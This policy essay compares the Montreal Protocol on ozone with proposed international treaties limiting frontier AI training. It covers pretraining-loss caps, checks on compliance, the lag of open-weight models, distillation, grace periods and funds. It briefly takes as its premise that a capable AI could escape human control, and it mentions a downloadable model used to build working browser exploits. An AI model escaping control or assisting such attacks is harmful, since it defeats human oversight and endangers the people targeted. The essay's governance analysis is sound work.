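A tonne of CFC-12 destroys the same amount of ozone whoever releases it, so negotiators could write its ozone-depleting potential into the treaty. For AI, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph 2026) proposes regulating physical computing power, because judgements of what a model can do are subjective. Inspectors can at least count chips, but *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) points out that a cap on the computing power used in training would not stop progress, since developers could still improve their data and algorithms.

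In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. Each company would promise not to train a model below a given loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. This limit would account for gains in efficiency, which a cap on computing power misses.

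In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the equivalent figures for the company but warned that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. The omission is large, as Lorica (2026) shows in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* by comparing two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit based on loss would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time.

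Lorica reports that Anthropic also expects a limit on pretraining to encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Limits on CFCs similarly drove companies to HCFCs and HFCs, and the parties had to amend the treaty to cover them. Mowshowitz adds that companies split text into units differently and train on different data, so their losses are hard to compare. The Montreal Protocol compares chemicals by their ozone-depleting potential, but nobody has yet worked out how to convert one company's loss into another's.

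The ozone treaty also relied on a proxy, because it measured consumption rather than the gas that escaped. But most of the CFCs a country consumed would eventually leak out, so consumption was a good measure of the eventual harm. Computing power is a less stable proxy, because its relationship to what a model can do changes every year.

Outsiders would also find AI harder to check. The stations at Gosan and Hateruma could detect illegal CFC-11 without any factory's permission. By contrast, when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company controlled some of what could be published. The resulting *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it might help other developers.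 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are "getting harder to measure", so checking is becoming more difficult even with full access.

### Whether companies could sell a substitute

People bought CFCs to keep food cold and clean circuit boards, and other chemicals could do the same jobs. It is hard to say what the equivalent substitute would be for AI. If the fear is that a sufficiently able model will escape human control, the danger comes from the same abilities that customers pay for, so a less able model would be a worse product.

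The usual reply is that CFC substitutes were not ready in 1987 either. *How to Flip the Script for a Real Fossil Fuel Phaseout* rejects the view that ozone was an easy problem. It describes goals that were at first out of reach and temporary exemptions for essential uses that had no alternative. *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) recounts that DuPont called alternatives technically impossible for years, then announced workable ones shortly after the signing. That account oversimplifies, because DuPont had said in 1986 that substitutes could be on the market in about five years. But Dugoua's patent counts support the main point, that serious work on substitutes followed the treaty.

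A limit on dangerous AI might likewise lead companies to develop safer AI if they expected to profit from it. Christoph proposes tradable permits weighted by risk, which would reward developers for safety work and independent evaluations. The weights would correspond to ozone-depleting potential, and a company with a safer model would presumably need fewer permits.

The reply works better for some dangers than for others. In 1987 chemists already knew the substitute molecules, whereas nobody has a design for a highly capable AI that is known to be safe. Finke discusses research towards AI with mathematical proofs of safety, but says that how to tell when the risk has fallen far enough is an open problem. For more familiar dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, a company can already sell much the same model with safeguards, but these may not last once it publishes the weights, because users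 can then modify the model.

### Shared harm and private gain

Finke assumes that the most important risks from AI threaten all of humanity, not only the states that develop it. If so, AI resembles ozone in this respect, because an uncontrollable system built in California would threaten Brazil even if Brazil had built none.

States have conflicting interests over other harms from AI. A government may well gain from AI that can break into a rival's computers, whereas no government gained by damaging a rival's ozone layer. Researchers at Epoch AI got GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, to build working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. An intelligence agency might see that ability as a reason for its country to stay outside a treaty.

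The economic gain from staying outside an AI treaty could also be much larger. In 1987 goods and services involving CFCs made up well under 1 per cent of the American economy, and most of that business survived the change of chemicals. Finke assumes governments would expect unrestricted AI to raise economic growth substantially for a long time. If AI added one percentage point a year, a country that gave it up would have an economy about 9 per cent smaller after ten years than it would have had otherwise. If that loss is more than the members could withhold from a nonparty, the treaty would have no tipping point.

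But most countries could not get that gain by themselves. Kenya, for example, has to buy most of its advanced AI abroad whether or not it joins a treaty, and it would be worse off if the sellers refused to deal with it. Such a country would give up little by joining, as was true of countries without CFC factories. The difficulty lies with the United States and China. On EPA's figures, the United States would have benefited from limiting CFCs even if nobody else had, so it did not need to trust its rivals very much. If either the United States or China limited AI alone, it would have to worry that the other would pull ahead.

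### Agreement on the science, and the time left

The negotiators of 1987 also acted before they had the evidence. But they had a theory that scientists could test by measuring the air, and the results arrived within six months of the signing. No similar test, short of building a future AI, can show whether it would escape control. Finke cites a statement, signed by leading AI figures in the United States and China, that treats the risk as being as serious as nuclear war. Its signers can still disagree about how likely the disaster is and when it might happen.

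Forecasts of timing differ widely. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project (2026) expects that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless AI development is deliberately and substantially slowed. Its forecasters give AI a 35 to 65 per cent chance of beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the slower pace of change in people and organisations will determine when the effects come. They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient.

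Davidson (2026) takes a position between the two in *Updates from METR report*. METR's findings at Anthropic persuaded him that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought. He is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could hold it back.

If the AI Futures Project is right, a ten-year grace period would end long after limits could do any good. There may be time for one if Kapoor and colleagues are right, but then there is also less reason to accept a treaty that strictly limits training.

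### A trade ban when models are files

A state shut out of the market for AI models could download one with published weights, so the severity of the ban depends on how far these open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by looking up when a closed model first reached the same score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives several estimates from its own index. For cyber abilities there are estimates from Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and from Britain's AI Security Institute, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

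| Source | What it compares | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 in most of 2025 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 93 days; 177 for the best American open model |

The tests differ, so the table does not show a trend. Raschka's figure also depends on when it is measured. The leading open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. He adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

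On these numbers, a state that lost access to every closed model would fall back by three to seven months. That is a mild penalty compared with losing its supply of CFCs, and the state would still have abilities that already worry governments. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an alliance of English-speaking countries, warned about AI-assisted attacks. Uren (2026) takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep powerful hacking abilities out of the wrong hands.

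The penalty for staying outside the treaty would grow if members stopped publishing model weights. China would have to join, since the best open models are Chinese. Outsiders would then have only the weights already published and whatever improvements they could make themselves.

Outsiders also need chips to run a model. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. It still planned to release the weights so that others could host the model. An outsider short of chips could have a strong model but be unable to offer it to most of its citizens. This would hurt its economy, which helps if the aim is to make it join. But a small group could still use the model for an attack, because that takes far fewer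 chips than serving a whole country.

How much outsiders would lose also depends on distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of doing this on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters reports in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials defended it as standard practice. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

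If the American official is right, members could lengthen the lag considerably by refusing to sell AI services to outsiders, and the ban would be stronger than the table suggests. If distillation is only one factor, the lag might grow by a month or two. Either way, members would have to stop outsiders from buying access through intermediaries, which would be at least as hard as catching smuggled CFCs.

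### A grace period when one project might be enough

China's extra CFCs between 1996 and 2007 did some damage, but they could not undo everyone else's cuts. The draft treaties against superintelligence assume that a single successful project would be a disaster. How strong this objection is depends on how likely such a project is to succeed. If $n$ projects continue during a delay of $T$ years and each has an independent chance $p$ of causing a catastrophe in any one year, the total risk is

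$$1-(1-p)^{nT}$$

For a delay of ten years, some invented values of $p$ give these results:

| Yearly risk per project | Ten projects | One project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 per cent | 18 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 87 per cent | 18 per cent |
| 30 per cent | Nearly 100 per cent | 97 per cent |

Stopping nine projects out of ten removes almost nine-tenths of the risk in the first row, much as it would with CFC factories, but hardly any in the last row. People who think each project is very dangerous therefore cannot accept a grace period for even one country with a serious AI industry, while people who think the danger is small or remote could treat AI more like ozone.

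It would also be hard to decide which countries qualify for a delay. Article 5 used consumption per person. By Epoch AI's figures, the AI chips the United States has received provide about thirty times as much computing power per person as China's, so a similar test would probably give extra time to China, the world's second-largest AI developer. According to Tech Policy Press, when the Kyoto Protocol exempted China from cutting its emissions, American politicians feared that the United States would limit itself while China's economy grew freely. They have also attacked China's status as a developing country for years. A treaty could instead name the countries that get more time, as the Kigali Amendment did, and leave China out.

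Even a small country would not stay harmless throughout a ten-year delay. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year. A country that could do nothing dangerous when its delay began might later be able to do what the leaders had done about a year earlier.

A short delay for administrative work is easier to defend. A government that has no large data centres can immediately accept a limit on training but may need several years to set up a regulator. Giving it that time adds little risk if other members' inspectors can work there in the meantime.

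### A fund when latecomers want capability

The Multilateral Fund bought equipment that ran without CFCs. Under an AI treaty, a government may mainly want the chips and models that the treaty restricts, so a fund that simply handed out chips would help its recipients break the rules. The Multilateral Fund's $695 million budget for 2027–29 would buy around 22,000 H100 chips at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each. Linked together, they could carry out $10^{24}$ operations in about half a day, which is the level at which the draft treaties would ban a training run.

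The costs of joining an AI treaty would also be harder to check than those of a refrigerator factory, because the main one would be lost economic growth, and no committee could verify a claim for growth that never happened.

Members could instead share the benefits. Christoph suggests spending the money from permit auctions on AI infrastructure and auditing in emerging economies. Members could also host chips for latecomers in monitored data centres, or give them cheap access to approved models. Either would give latecomers AI capability without control of the hardware, which would suit a country like Kenya that mostly wants to use AI in hospitals and offices.

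A fund that provided access to hosted AI models would appeal less to India or China than the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund did, because relying on a hosted model gives its supplier power over a country's economy. India also feared relying on developed countries for ozone technology, according to the Stimson Center, but nobody abroad could switch off a factory once the Fund had paid to convert it. To be worth as much to its recipients, an AI fund would need some guarantee of continued access, perhaps from several suppliers in different countries.

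### Adjusting limits within months

An ozone adjustment takes a year. In that time, a fixed limit on training operations would become about three times as loose at the historical rate of progress. Members of an AI treaty could handle steady progress with a schedule agreed in advance, like the Protocol's dated cuts. A limit that fell by two-thirds every year would stay about equally strict without further decisions. But progress has not been steady. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data that OpenAI published on its models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast, after that.

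Suppose that negotiators in January 2026 had set a limit 0.15 below the loss of the best model at the time. Developers would have needed almost seven years to reach it at the past rate of progress, but less than one year at the new rate.

The acceleration may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the jump is a measurement artefact, though he doubts it. If either explanation is right, the loss would soon go back to falling more slowly. The negotiators would still have misjudged the first year, and a treaty that takes a year to change could not have corrected the mistake in time.

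A limit might also slow progress in efficiency. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, one technique makes a run of $10^{20}$ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of $10^{25}$ four times as efficient. Companies limited to runs below $10^{24}$ operations would miss some of these gains, so efficiency gains would weaken the limit slightly more slowly than the historical trend implies. Davidson thinks the effect on the pace of AI-driven research is probably small.

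An AI treaty would also have to plan for loosening its limits. The ozone parties rarely had to, because few people wanted CFCs back once substitutes were available. Finke expects members to want the benefits of AI as soon as it is safe to have them, and he warns that companies would try to meet the letter of any condition for raising the limit. He recommends a fixed period of restraint while a new organisation decides what the conditions should be. Members could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. That period is based partly on how fast an outsider could build a large data centre, which has taken around four months at the fastest so far.

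### A treaty for a narrow class of systems

Several of these difficulties would be smaller if the treaty covered only the most dangerous systems. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* argues that its plan would not hinder most current AI development. If a treaty restricted only training runs larger than any so far, a handful of companies would have to change their plans, and everyone else could keep using AI much as before. Most countries would then gain nothing by staying outside the treaty, and the fund would have far less to compensate. The Protocol also started with limited controls, covering eight chemicals and requiring a 50 per cent cut.

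Villalobos and Maas favour a framework convention with a wide scope and firm obligations on the few issues where states already agree. The ozone negotiators did something similar between 1985 and 1987, except that they put the firm obligations in a later protocol instead of the first treaty.

A narrow class of AI systems does not stay narrow, unlike the five CFCs on the Montreal Protocol's original list. CFC-12 is the same molecule today as in 1987, and none of the five became easier to make at small scale. If models that need a large data centre this year can run on consumer hardware next year, a limit on the most dangerous systems will either spread to far more developers or stop covering some of the systems it was meant for. A narrow treaty would therefore be easiest to agree at the start, but members would soon have to decide whether to extend it to companies and countries that had joined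 on the understanding that it did not affect them.
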